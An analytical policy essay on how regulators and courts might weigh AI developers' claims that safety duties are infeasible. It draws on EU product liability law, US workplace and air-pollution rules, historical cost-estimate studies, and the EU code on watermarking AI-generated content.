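The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy do not by themselves give a right to compensation.

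Under European Union product liability law, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under the law's preamble, the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer actually knew. A developer therefore cannot rely on the defense just because it never read the paper describing a flaw. The relevant period includes the time during which the manufacturer controls the product, for instance because it can still send updates, so research published after a model's release can also defeat the defense.

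This defense depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be repaired. Developers know that language models sometimes invent facts. If an invented dosage injures a patient and the court finds the product defective, the developer cannot rely on the defense merely because nobody knows how to stop such errors. An English court reached the same result under the previous directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but had no test to identify the infected bags, and the court still held the suppliers liable. Member states may also remove the defense by keeping older national rules or adopting new ones for specific categories of product.

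The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hopeless in many AI cases without help. The directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, including documents it has to compile for the case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. One of the preamble's examples is a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

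### The five excuses compared

| Field | Who proves the excuse | What that party must have tried | What the excuse achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The party that did not perform | A reasonable substitute, if the agreed means of delivery failed | No breach, though a court may still divide the losses |
| US workplace safety | The employer, after the government proves a violation | Another protective measure, unless none was feasible | The citation fails |
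| Contempt of court | The person who disobeyed, who must at least produce evidence | Reasonable efforts to obey | No contempt while the inability lasts, but the underlying debt or duty usually remains |
| EU state aid | The government, or the Commission if it decides not to order recovery | Real steps, and proposals for recovering at least part of the money | No recovery of the part that is impossible |
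| EU product liability | The manufacturer | Nothing in particular, since the test is what accessible knowledge could have revealed | No compensation under the directive |

### Who should carry the burden for AI

In each of these fields, whoever wants the excuse has to supply the evidence for it, usually after the other side has shown that a duty existed and went unmet. The same rule should apply to AI developers who ask to be excused from an existing safety duty. They should bear the burdens of both production and persuasion.

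One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, given in North Dakota, is that the developer has the evidence. The stronger reason is that if the regulator had to prove a measure was feasible, a developer could improve its chances by running no experiments, since any promising result would help the regulator. A developer that must prove infeasibility loses if it has not investigated.

The rule that OSHRC followed in 1986 has some merit. A government agency sees a whole industry, so an AI regulator that has inspected several developers may know of a method that a small company has never heard of. It would be unfair for the regulator to withhold the method and then rule against the company for not having tried it. The regulator should therefore name the alternatives it knows about, as the Commission did in its letters to Italy, and the developer should answer each one and add any others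 it can find. If a rival's trade secrets prevent the regulator from describing a method, it should not count that method against the developer.

When the US workplace safety agency issues a standard, it must show that the industry in general can meet it. An employer that wants an exception must then prove that its own case is different. AI rules could divide the burden in the same way. A developer that lobbies against a draft rule hasn't breached anything, so the courts' rules don't apply to it directly. Lawmakers can still ask it for the same evidence, and they have more reason to, because dropping the duty would excuse every developer at once.

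The Montessori judgment adds a duty for officials who are inclined to accept a claim of impossibility. If a regulator agrees that a developer cannot remove intimate images of a person from its model, the regulator should have to show that it checked whether the difficulty was real and whether a partial remedy, such as blocking the person's name in prompts, was available. The person affected should not have to find a method that works.

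Whether a developer's own limitations count should depend on what it asks for. A start-up with two engineers may truthfully say that it cannot build a monitoring system by March. That is a reason to suspend daily fines, as with the parent who has no money, but a poor reason to release the start-up from the duty, because it could buy a system from another company or delay its product.

### Evidence for a negative

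None of the five fields requires a party claiming impossibility to rule out every method that anyone might ever invent. The construction company had to address nets and catch platforms, and Italy a short list of records and procedures. Developers can object that this burden is impossible to carry because nobody can prove that no method exists. That is true of most claims that lack a mathematical proof, but the objection applies only to a stricter standard than these fields use.

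Failed attempts are also evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much they are worth. Let *q* be the probability, before any testing, that a workable method exists. Let *d* be the chance that one attempt would find it if it does. After *n* independent failures, the probability that a workable method exists is

*q*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*].

Suppose *q*, the initial probability that a method exists, is 50 percent, and the developer has failed five times. If each attempt was thorough enough to have a 30 percent chance of finding an existing method, *q* falls to 14 percent. If the attempts were half-hearted, with a 5 percent chance each, it falls only to 44 percent. An official who needs to be 80 percent sure that the task is impossible should accept the claim in the first case and reject it in the second. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but five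 versions of the same technique are closer to one attempt than to five.

Nobody will know *q* and *d* exactly, but the formula indicates what to ask for. A developer can reasonably provide:

- a dated list of the published methods and commercial tools it found, with a reason for each one it did not try
- full results for those it tried, including the settings, the computing time and any partial success
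- a test of the best methods in combination, since methods that fail alone may work together
- internal documents that point the other way, such as an engineer's estimate that a method would work with three more months
- enough access for an independent tester to repeat the most important experiment.

Regulators should insist most on the fourth item, even though companies will like it least. A company can choose which experiments to describe, but it wrote its internal messages before it knew it would need an excuse. Relying on those messages will sometimes be unfair, because engineers are often too optimistic, so the company should have a chance to explain why an estimate was wrong.

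Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees the evidence. Under the product liability directive, courts can restrict access to a few people or order redacted copies, and an AI regulator could do the same. This would keep a company's methods from its competitors. A company that still refuses to produce evidence is in much the same position as Rylander, who said he had no records and would not answer questions about them.

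The amount of evidence should also depend on the size of the request. A university group that wants two more months to document a small model could submit a page or two. A large developer that wants permanent relief from a shutdown requirement should provide everything on the list and repeat the search whenever the regulator reviews the exemption.

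## How past claims of impossibility turned out

The history of regulation can provide a starting estimate of how often claims of impossibility are true. It includes some well-known cases in which industry was wrong, as well as some in which it was right.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the company B.F. Goodrich told US health officials that workers at one of its PVC plants had died of a very rare liver cancer. Other companies soon reported deaths too. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, issued an emergency rule that cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 50. In October it set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours.

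In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Second Circuit, 1975), manufacturers challenged the permanent limit, arguing that engineering could never reduce exposure that far. They had credible support, because a consultant hired by the government had found "significant engineering uncertainty or infeasibility" below 10 to 15 parts per million at PVC plants. OSHA admitted it had no evidence of any plant reaching 1 part per million.

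The court upheld the limit anyway. It noted that companies had made similar predictions about the emergency limit, then improved vastly within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 in about half a year. Many companies still sent workers into the reactors to chip residue off the walls, although machines or high-pressure water could do the job. The judges concluded that the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply.

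The judges' confidence was justified. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared eight OSHA rules with their results. It found that the industry complied fully within 18 months. The government's consultant had predicted a cost of about $1 billion, but companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. OSHA had expected most of the improvements, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. Within a year, companies also had a new production process that lowered exposure, which OSHA had not foreseen.

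Full compliance refutes the prediction that the rule would threaten the survival of most plants. It does not disprove the manufacturers' claim in court that engineering alone could never reach the limit, because companies could comply by using respirators wherever engineering fell short.

### Predicted and actual costs

Studies of many rules at once give a less dramatic picture. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules. Predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules, too low for 3, and either roughly right or impossible to classify for the rest.

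These findings do not show that half of all impossibility claims are false. The predictions came from government agencies, not companies. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study covering 25 rules, left out industry's own estimates because companies may exaggerate for strategic reasons. It mentions a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes & Bartlett, which found that industry overestimated costs by somewhat more than the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did. The predictions were also about cost, and an expensive measure is still possible, so even a perfect record of cost predictions would be only indirect evidence about impossibility.

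Low spending can also mean that companies did not comply. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 limit for coke oven emissions, mainly because many had not fully met it. Harrington and colleagues counted such cases as overestimates of total cost. But they found that OSHA and the EPA had underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they had overestimated it.

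Later research found a similar pattern but is no more conclusive. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports that agencies overestimated the costs of six of eight newer federal rules and underestimated those of the other two. Five of the six overestimates concerned energy standards for household appliances, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Morgenstern warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases.

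In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules to see why cost predictions go wrong. They found that for 10 of the rules, companies had complied in different ways than the agency expected. OSHA's 1987 formaldehyde limit, which was not in their sample, is another example. OSHA based its cost estimate for metal foundries on better ventilation and enclosed equipment. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most foundries instead switched to resins containing less formaldehyde, which were already on the market, and the industry spent about half the predicted amount.

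People often find such alternatives only once they have to. The 1999 version of the Harrington study mentions a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. Officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers changed their practices after the limit took effect and had to destroy only three cows.

### When the doubters were right

Lead is evidence that industry does not always exaggerate when it calls a rule infeasible. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. It gave the smelters that recycle old batteries five years to comply, relying partly on new smelting technologies that it expected to reach the market. The only American plant of this kind to use one of them went bankrupt, and another technology was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment found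 that most of these smelters had not met even the old limit by 1994.

But the smelters had not tried very hard. They had invested at most $20 million, compared with an OSHA estimate equivalent to $150 million, and OSHA had done little to make them invest more. They relied instead on respirators and better hygiene, which helped lower workers' blood lead levels. It is therefore unclear whether they failed for sixteen years because the limit was infeasible or because they never seriously tried to meet it.

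The doubters were more clearly right about cellulosic biofuel, which is made from materials such as wood chips and corn stalks. In 2007 the US Congress required fuel companies to use 100 million gallons of it in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. Hardly any factories could make it at the time. The law required the EPA to lower each year's quota if it expected production to fall short, and for 2012 the agency lowered it to 8.65 million gallons, but producers made only about 20,000 gallons.

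The oil industry's trade association sued over the 2012 quota and won in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013). The court held that the EPA had to predict production neutrally and could not aim high to encourage the biofuel industry. It also distinguished the quota from ordinary technology-forcing rules, which set a standard that existing technology cannot meet so that industry will develop technology that can. Those rules put pressure on the companies that are able to innovate, whereas the quota penalized refiners when other companies failed to produce the fuel. Credit prices for the biofuel program as a whole also suggest that the EPA was too optimistic. According to Morgenstern, the price of the credits that companies use to comply exceeded the agency's cost estimates by up to 1,400 percent in 2013, though speculation probably explains part of that.

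California's zero-emission vehicle mandate shows how a claim of infeasibility can be true at one date and false at another. In 1990 the state's air regulator required large carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they offered for sale there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003. The carmakers objected that batteries were too expensive and gave too little range. A panel of battery experts appointed by the regulator concluded in 1995 that better batteries would not be ready for mass production by 1998. In 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and it later weakened the 10 percent requirement. The carmakers were right about 1998, but by the early 2020s battery-powered cars had reached a tenth of new car sales in California.

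A claim of impossibility can stop being true within a few years. In 1984, OSHA limited exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment. Some experts wanted a limit of about 0.1 parts per million, but OSHA chose 1 part per million because instruments could not reliably measure less. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that OSHA was right at the time, but better instruments largely removed the obstacle soon afterwards.

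A measure can also prove unworkable when hardly anyone has objected to it. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use metal presses triggered by an electronic sensor, provided that an independent organization certified the safety system. OSHA expected many factories to adopt them. No organization offered to certify the systems, apparently because the business was too small to justify the risk of lawsuits, and by 1994 American factories had adopted few if any of the presses. Lawmakers who want outside auditors to certify AI systems should check that somebody is willing to do it.

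### OpenAI's claim about copyrighted data

Few impossibility claims by AI developers have been tested, but one of OpenAI's has come close. In written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, the company said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old would not meet people's needs.

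In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, a collection of about 8 terabytes of text, which they describe in *The Common Pile v0.1*. All of the text is in the public domain or under an open license, so anyone can use it. It comes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, government documents and old books. The researchers trained two models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. Each model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

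The second model averaged 57.4 percent on eleven standard tests. Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size that Meta released in 2023 and trained on a similar amount of text, averaged 55.8 percent. The openly licensed model was much better at writing code but much worse at choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation (64 percent against 76). Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, did considerably better than both, but its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

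The experiment showed that openly licensed text can produce more than a curiosity, but it did not refute OpenAI's statement, which was about leading models. Llama 2 7B was never a leading model, and the researchers had to train on the same text repeatedly to reach 2 trillion tokens. Showing that a leading model can be trained on such data would require finding far more of it or a way to learn more from each token.

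OpenAI's statement is also still true in a literal sense, because most openly licensed text is under copyright and the Common Pile includes such text. But the dispute was over using work without permission, which an open license gives and which OpenAI could also have paid for. It had already signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer in 2023. To support an exemption from copyright law, the company would have had to show that licensing enough material was infeasible, which requires an estimate of the cost.

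A Swiss project tested a more modest demand, that developers respect website owners' opt-outs from AI training. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Much of the text came from the web and was not openly licensed, but the developers left out websites whose owners had opted out, including copies of pages collected before the opt-out. This is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs at a large scale, but it is little evidence about whether one can train only on licensed text.

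### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Campaigners like to collect industry predictions that failed, and vinyl chloride and the American car emission limits of the 1970s are favorites. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Evidence*, for example, links to several charts that compare industry's forecasts with the real costs. Such lists can show that industry is sometimes wrong, but not how often, because the people who compile them don't look for cases where industry was right, such as the lead smelters.

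Academic samples have a milder version of the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that its eight cases leaned toward controversial rules. In the 1999 version of the Harrington study, 8 of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation. Agencies had overestimated the costs of 7 of those 8. The researchers suggest that economists study these rules more often because they favor them and can get the data more easily. Fraas and colleagues add that earlier reviews were small and often covered the same rules.

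Companies also influence which errors get corrected. When an agency's estimate is far too low, the affected companies complain and the agency corrects it, but they have no reason to complain about an estimate that is far too high. Even an unbiased agency would therefore publish more overestimates than underestimates.

The most serious gap in the record is that it covers only rules that governments adopted. When officials believe an impossibility claim, they usually drop the rule, and nobody finds out whether companies could have met it. This could bias the record in either direction. If officials are good at recognizing true claims, the surviving rules are those with the weakest objections, and industry looks less honest than it is. If officials give in to false claims, the record leaves out the worst exaggerations.

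Delays also make it harder to judge past cost estimates. Harrington and colleagues point out that protests often postpone a rule, which gives companies time to find cheaper methods. The original estimate may have been fairly accurate for the original date, even if critics accuse the industry of exaggerating when the rule takes effect and costs little.

### How much a bare claim is worth

None of these studies measures how often companies call a feasible measure impossible, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that regulators propose 1,000 safety measures, of which 300 are truly infeasible. Developers say "impossible" about 95 percent of the infeasible ones, which makes 285 true claims. They say the same about 60 percent of the 700 feasible ones, which makes 420 false claims. The probability that a claim is true is then

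285 / (285 + 420) ≈ 40 percent.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The claim raises the probability of infeasibility only from 30 to 40 percent, because developers would often make it about feasible measures too. Their silence would be much more informative, since only 15 of the 295 measures they don't object to are infeasible, or about 5 percent.

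Now suppose that a developer may claim impossibility only after an independent auditor has checked that it made a serious attempt. If this cuts false claims from 60 percent to 10 percent and leaves true ones alone, there are 285 true claims and 70 false ones. The probability that a claim is true rises to about 80 percent. The result also depends on how many measures are infeasible to begin with:

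| Share of measures that are infeasible | Probability after a bare claim | Probability after an audited claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 percent | 40 percent | 80 percent |
| 60 percent | 70 percent | 93 percent |

An audit can do harm if it is too expensive. Suppose small developers cannot afford one, so only half of the truly infeasible measures lead to a claim. Then 150 claims would be true and 70 false, so only 68 percent of audited claims would be right. Worse, the other 150 infeasible measures would go unchallenged, and developers would face duties they cannot meet. A regulator could avoid this by paying for the audit or by accepting a simpler one from small companies.

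The regulator also has to choose a starting figure for the measure at hand, and can use the historical cases as a guide. The vinyl chloride case supports starting low when a company is already making fast progress and controls the plants that need fixing, as the manufacturers were and did when they said "never". There is reason to start higher, at least for the date in question, when a measure depends on factories that other companies have not built, as the biofuel quota did, or on technologies that are not ready, as the lead limit and the zero-emission mandate did. A developer that halved its model's failure rate last year and now says it can go no further is in roughly Goodrich's position, and a regulator should ask what it has not yet tried.

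## Comparing the developer with the best available technique

A regulator needs to know what works elsewhere to ask what a developer has not yet tried. Environmental regulators have the same problem with factories, because owners know their equipment better than officials do. They therefore compare each factory with the best available technique, the most effective method shown to work at a tolerable cost. An owner who calls a limit unachievable then has to explain why other factories achieve it.

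### How the European Union sets emission limits

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, revised by *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers large industrial plants and intensive pig and poultry farms. Under the revised directive, the European Commission exchanges information about each industry with companies, national governments, environmental and health groups, and the European Chemicals Agency, and uses it to write a reference document on the industry's best techniques. The Commission also adopts formal conclusions, which include the emission levels that plants reach with those techniques. These levels are usually ranges because plants of the same type differ.

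The permitting authority must then set the strictest limit the plant can achieve. The operator must analyze whether it can meet the strict end of the range, so it cannot just ask for the most lenient figure. The authority is not allowed to require a particular technique, so the operator can choose how to meet the limit.

The authority can allow emissions above the range only if an assessment shows that the costs of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefits. The reason must be the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so an operator's weak finances do not qualify. The authority must publish its reasons and reconsider the exemption at least every four years.

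### The five steps in the United States

The US Clean Air Act requires the "best available control technology" at major new or modified sources of air pollution. Companies used to start their analysis with the least effective option and work up. According to the EPA (2015), a task force set up in 1986 found that applicants often proposed a limit at or near the legal minimum and gave little or no thought to anything stricter. In December 1987 the agency reversed the order, so applicants now start with the most effective option and must justify every step down from it.

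A draft manual by the EPA (1990) explains the procedure in detail, and Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* refers applicants to it. The five steps are:

1. List every available option, including methods from similar industries and other countries, cleaner production processes, and combinations.
2. Remove the options that are technically infeasible at this plant.
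3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Weigh the energy, environmental and economic effects of the top option. If they rule it out, record why and consider the next one.
5. Choose the most effective option that remains.

A thorough list of options can be longer than it first appears. In the manual's example, a factory that wants to coat electronic resistors has four options, including a water-based coating that nobody has used on similar products. Three of the four can also be combined with each other, which brings the total to eight.

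An applicant who wants to rule out an option as infeasible must give a "clearly documented" demonstration, based on "physical, chemical, and engineering principles", of why it could not work at their plant. If the option already works at a similar plant, the authority presumes that it will work at the applicant's too. Neither a supplier's guarantee nor its refusal to give one is enough to prove whether an option is feasible. A method still in pilot testing does not count as available, because the EPA did not expect applicants to wait for research.

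If money would solve a technical difficulty, the applicant must treat the option as feasible and raise the cost at step 4. Otherwise, applicants could call an expensive option infeasible and eliminate it before anyone compared its cost with the pollution it would prevent. Even at step 4, the relevant cost is that of removing the pollution, and applicants generally cannot reject an option because they themselves cannot afford it.

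Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tons of a pollutant a year. One filter would remove 900 tons for $900,000, or $1,000 a ton. A better filter would remove 980 tons for $1.7 million. That is about $1,735 a ton on average, but each of the extra 80 tons costs $10,000. The EPA asks for both the average and the incremental figure. An applicant might use the incremental figure to reject the better filter, but it would still have to install the cheaper filter.

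The EPA has not usually made companies build a different kind of facility. A company that wanted a coal-fired power plant had to consider a coal boiler designed to pollute less, but it did not have to consider a gas turbine unless a state asked it to. AI regulators will need a similar distinction. Asking a developer to filter its training data is like asking for a cleaner boiler, whereas asking it to replace a language model with a simple system that anyone can understand is more like asking for a gas turbine. A regulator should have to show that the possible harm is grave before it asks a developer to build a different kind of system.

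### Best practice and the state of the art in AI

The EU's codes of practice are the closest AI equivalent to these reference documents. The safety chapter of the code for general-purpose AI applies to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes three definitions that matter for infeasibility claims:

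- **Best practice** is whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the time.
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

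A company cannot show that a measure is appropriate just by pointing out that its competitors use it. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The best available technique usually lies between best practice and the state of the art. It need not be in use at most companies, but somebody must have shown that it works.

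Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires AI-generated content to be marked, uses a less demanding standard. It refers only to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which need not include the latest experiments. A watermark that researchers published last month might be state of the art under the code for general-purpose AI but not under Article 50(2). A developer who says something is beyond the state of the art should therefore say which definition it is using.

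### The five steps applied to marking

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) explains how providers can make marks effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, as Article 50(2) requires. The Commission published it in June 2026. According to Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of that month (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, 2026). Signing is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance.

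The drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for images, audio, video or text inside files such as PDFs. Signatories must therefore mark such content in two layers, by attaching metadata to the file with a digital signature that reveals tampering, and by embedding an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

One layer is enough in two cases. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark. A physical product that generates content in a closed environment, mainly to give instructions, also needs only one layer, provided technical measures stop the content from leaving that environment.

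The table applies the American steps to an image that someone will post online and to a chatbot's answer. The code contains no error rates, so the ranking is an inference from how the techniques work.

| Step | Image | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| List the options | Metadata, watermark, fingerprinting, forensic detection, combinations | Metadata, watermark, logging, forensic detection, combinations |
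| Remove the infeasible | Forensic detection | Forensic detection, metadata, and watermarks in very short text |
| Rank the rest | Metadata, watermark and fingerprinting together, then metadata and watermark | Watermark and logging together, then watermark alone |
| Weigh the costs | Fingerprinting raises problems of privacy, security and scale | Logging keeps a copy of everything the chatbot writes |
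| Choose | Metadata and watermark | Watermark |

Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generation leaves even in unmarked content. Bontcheva and colleagues left it optional because they did not consider it mature enough, much as the EPA treated pilot-stage methods. This leaves it unclear who is liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it, as Slaughter and May (2026) points out.

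#### Images

Using both metadata and a watermark is better than using one because they fail in different ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that sharing an image online removes its metadata 60 percent of the time and destroys its watermark 10 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the image loses both marks 6 percent of the time. Real failures may coincide, for example when someone takes a screenshot and then crops it.

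A developer might attach only metadata and argue that robust marking is infeasible because anyone can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. This argument fails at step 2 because a watermark can survive changes that remove metadata, and a developer that cannot build a watermark may use another company's.

The choice of watermark also matters. Francati and colleagues erased one recent image watermark by cropping and resizing. This is a reason to rank that watermark low, but it does not show that image watermarks are infeasible. Under the code, marks should withstand ordinary edits, including cropping, so a developer that uses this watermark should have to explain why it did not choose one that survives cropping.

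The American procedure would be stricter than the code about storing fingerprints of images. It would require a developer that leaves fingerprinting out to show why the extra detections are not worth the cost and the loss of privacy, whereas the code requires no reason. The code's drafters may have judged the costs correctly, but no developer has to produce figures that would confirm their judgment.

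Ranking is the weakest step for now. Signatories must measure how often their detectors make mistakes on untouched content, after typical edits, and after deliberate attacks. But no recognized benchmarks exist yet, so companies may use internal ones. A regulator that relies on those results is again trusting one company's word, unless it runs its own tests.

#### Text

A developer has a good infeasibility defense for leaving metadata out of free-form text, because a plain sequence of characters has nowhere to store it. The defense no longer applies when the text goes into a file format that can carry metadata. If a chatbot exports its answer as a Word document, for example, the code requires both layers.

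Watermarks are also harder to detect reliably in short texts. Suppose that a secret key marks half of all possible tokens at each point in a text, and that a watermarked model chooses marked tokens 60 percent of the time instead of 50. A detector that flags any text with at least 60 percent marked tokens will catch about half of the watermarked texts. It will also wrongly flag about 10 percent of human texts that are 50 tokens long, 0.3 percent of those that are 200 tokens long, and fewer than one in a billion of those that are 1,000 tokens long.

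Real watermarks differ from this example, but they all need a minimum amount of text. Bontcheva and colleagues put the minimum for basic reliability at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and expect it to fall as methods improve. Signatories do not have to watermark anything shorter. They may also restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers. At an error rate of 0.3 percent, a university that checked 10,000 honest short essays would wrongly accuse about 30 students.

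The attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Harel-Canada and colleagues succeeded to very different degrees. They support the claim that no text watermark can withstand every determined attacker, but they do not excuse a developer that adds no watermark.

#### Time to comply

Developers can no longer rely on needing more time to comply. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer systems had no grace period. Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines exclude translations, source code and short outputs, among other things, from the duty.

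### When nobody tries

If every company in an industry neglects a problem, the best available technique will be a poor one. America's lead smelters invested little in cleaner technology for years, so comparing them with one another would have made each look reasonable. The same could happen in AI because so few companies build the most advanced models. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and "best practice" is whatever those providers accept. A promise like Anthropic's to match competitors' safeguards has the same weakness. The marking code does little to help because it encourages, but does not require, companies to invest in better techniques.

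Environmental law offers several partial answers. The American list of available methods includes those from other industries, which matters for AI because safety techniques have often been used for longer elsewhere. For example, companies used watermarks to fight piracy and measure audiences before anyone put them in AI-generated images. The EU bases its limits on what the best plants achieve, so one good performer can raise the standard for everyone. That could discourage a company from inventing a better safeguard, because the company would then have to use it. But its competitors would have to catch up, which would give the company an advantage.

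The 2024 directive also encourages new techniques directly. An EU innovation center collects information on them, and authorities can relax a plant's limits for up to 30 months while the operator tests one. If the best available techniques are not enough to meet an environmental quality standard, the permit must include additional measures. AI regulators should adopt that last rule. A developer that uses the best available safeguard has done no less than others, but the remaining risk may be too high to release the model. Lawmakers can also demand more than current technology can deliver.

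The marking code takes a small step in that direction. When the Commission published it, no established standard let one tool check for every company's watermark. According to the IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, fact-checkers have had to upload images by hand to each AI provider's system. The drafters gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, rather than treating the lack of a standard as proof of infeasibility. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, while the final code makes this one of several options.

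### Secret methods

A regulator can compare developers only if it knows what methods they use, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret. The marking code requires signatories to give authorities their documentation on request, but not to publish it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger public reporting requirements in its comments on the second draft.

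Factories have trade secrets too, and the Industrial Emissions Directive has rules for handling them. Companies give confidential data to the Commission, which can share it with officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else normally sees an anonymised version. If anonymising the data would make it useless, representatives of industry associations and campaign groups can also see the original after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

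Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are so few leading developers that it may be easy to guess whose results are whose. A regulator could instead publish the level of performance that somebody has reached without describing the method, such as that one image watermark survives cropping 95 percent of the time. This would show that the task is possible, and the regulator could then ask another developer for a more thorough search before accepting that it cannot do the same. It would not defeat that developer's infeasibility defense, since a method that the developer cannot buy or build is not available to it.

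### Methods that age quickly

The EU aims to review each industrial reference document every eight years, which would be far too slow for AI. Eight years before the marking deadline, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The AI Office will review the marking code at least every two years. The safety chapter's drafters suggested a similar schedule for that chapter, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even in two years, a technique can go from a research paper to a common product.

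The American procedure works better here because each applicant has to make a new list. The EPA expected applicants to search technical journals, permits and its database of earlier decisions, and to ask suppliers and consultants. An AI regulator could require a new list for every major model release and keep a public register of tested safeguards to make the search easier. Bontcheva and colleagues mention a possible EU repository of recognized marking technologies, which could serve as such a register.

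Developers can fairly object that they cannot rebuild a product every time someone publishes a better method. The regulator could judge each model against the techniques available shortly before its release, and require later updates only where practical. For example, replacing a watermark that a separate program adds to finished images is much easier than retraining the model that makes them.

### Methods that work on one model but not another

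A safeguard that works on one model may fail on another because the models differ in size, design or use. The two main ways of adding a watermark illustrate the problem. A program that marks an image after the model has made it depends little on the model, so it should work equally well with a competitor's. But if the competitor lets people download its model, they can leave the program out. A watermark that the model itself produces is harder to leave out, but the developer has to adapt it to each model.

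The EPA's presumption is a sensible starting point. If a safeguard works on a similar model, the regulator should presume that it will work on the developer's model unless the developer identifies a difference that matters. Pointing out that its model is larger is not enough without a reason to think that size affects the safeguard. The presumption should be weaker when the only evidence comes from a much smaller model, or when the developer offers its model for download and the similar model runs on its own developer's computers.

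A factory owner may have to build expensive equipment to find out whether it works, but a developer can often test a new watermark on its model in a few days. A developer that claims a competitor's method would fail should be able to show the results of trying it.

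## Judging whether the developer tried hard enough

When no competitor has a method to copy, the regulator has to ask how seriously the developer searched for one. The harder the developer tried, the stronger the evidence its failure provides that the task is infeasible. Effort also matters for fairness, because a company that never tried has little ground to complain when a regulator refuses to excuse it.

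The clearest precedent is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which let carmakers delay new pollution limits only if they had made "all good faith efforts" to meet them, so someone had to judge whether they had.

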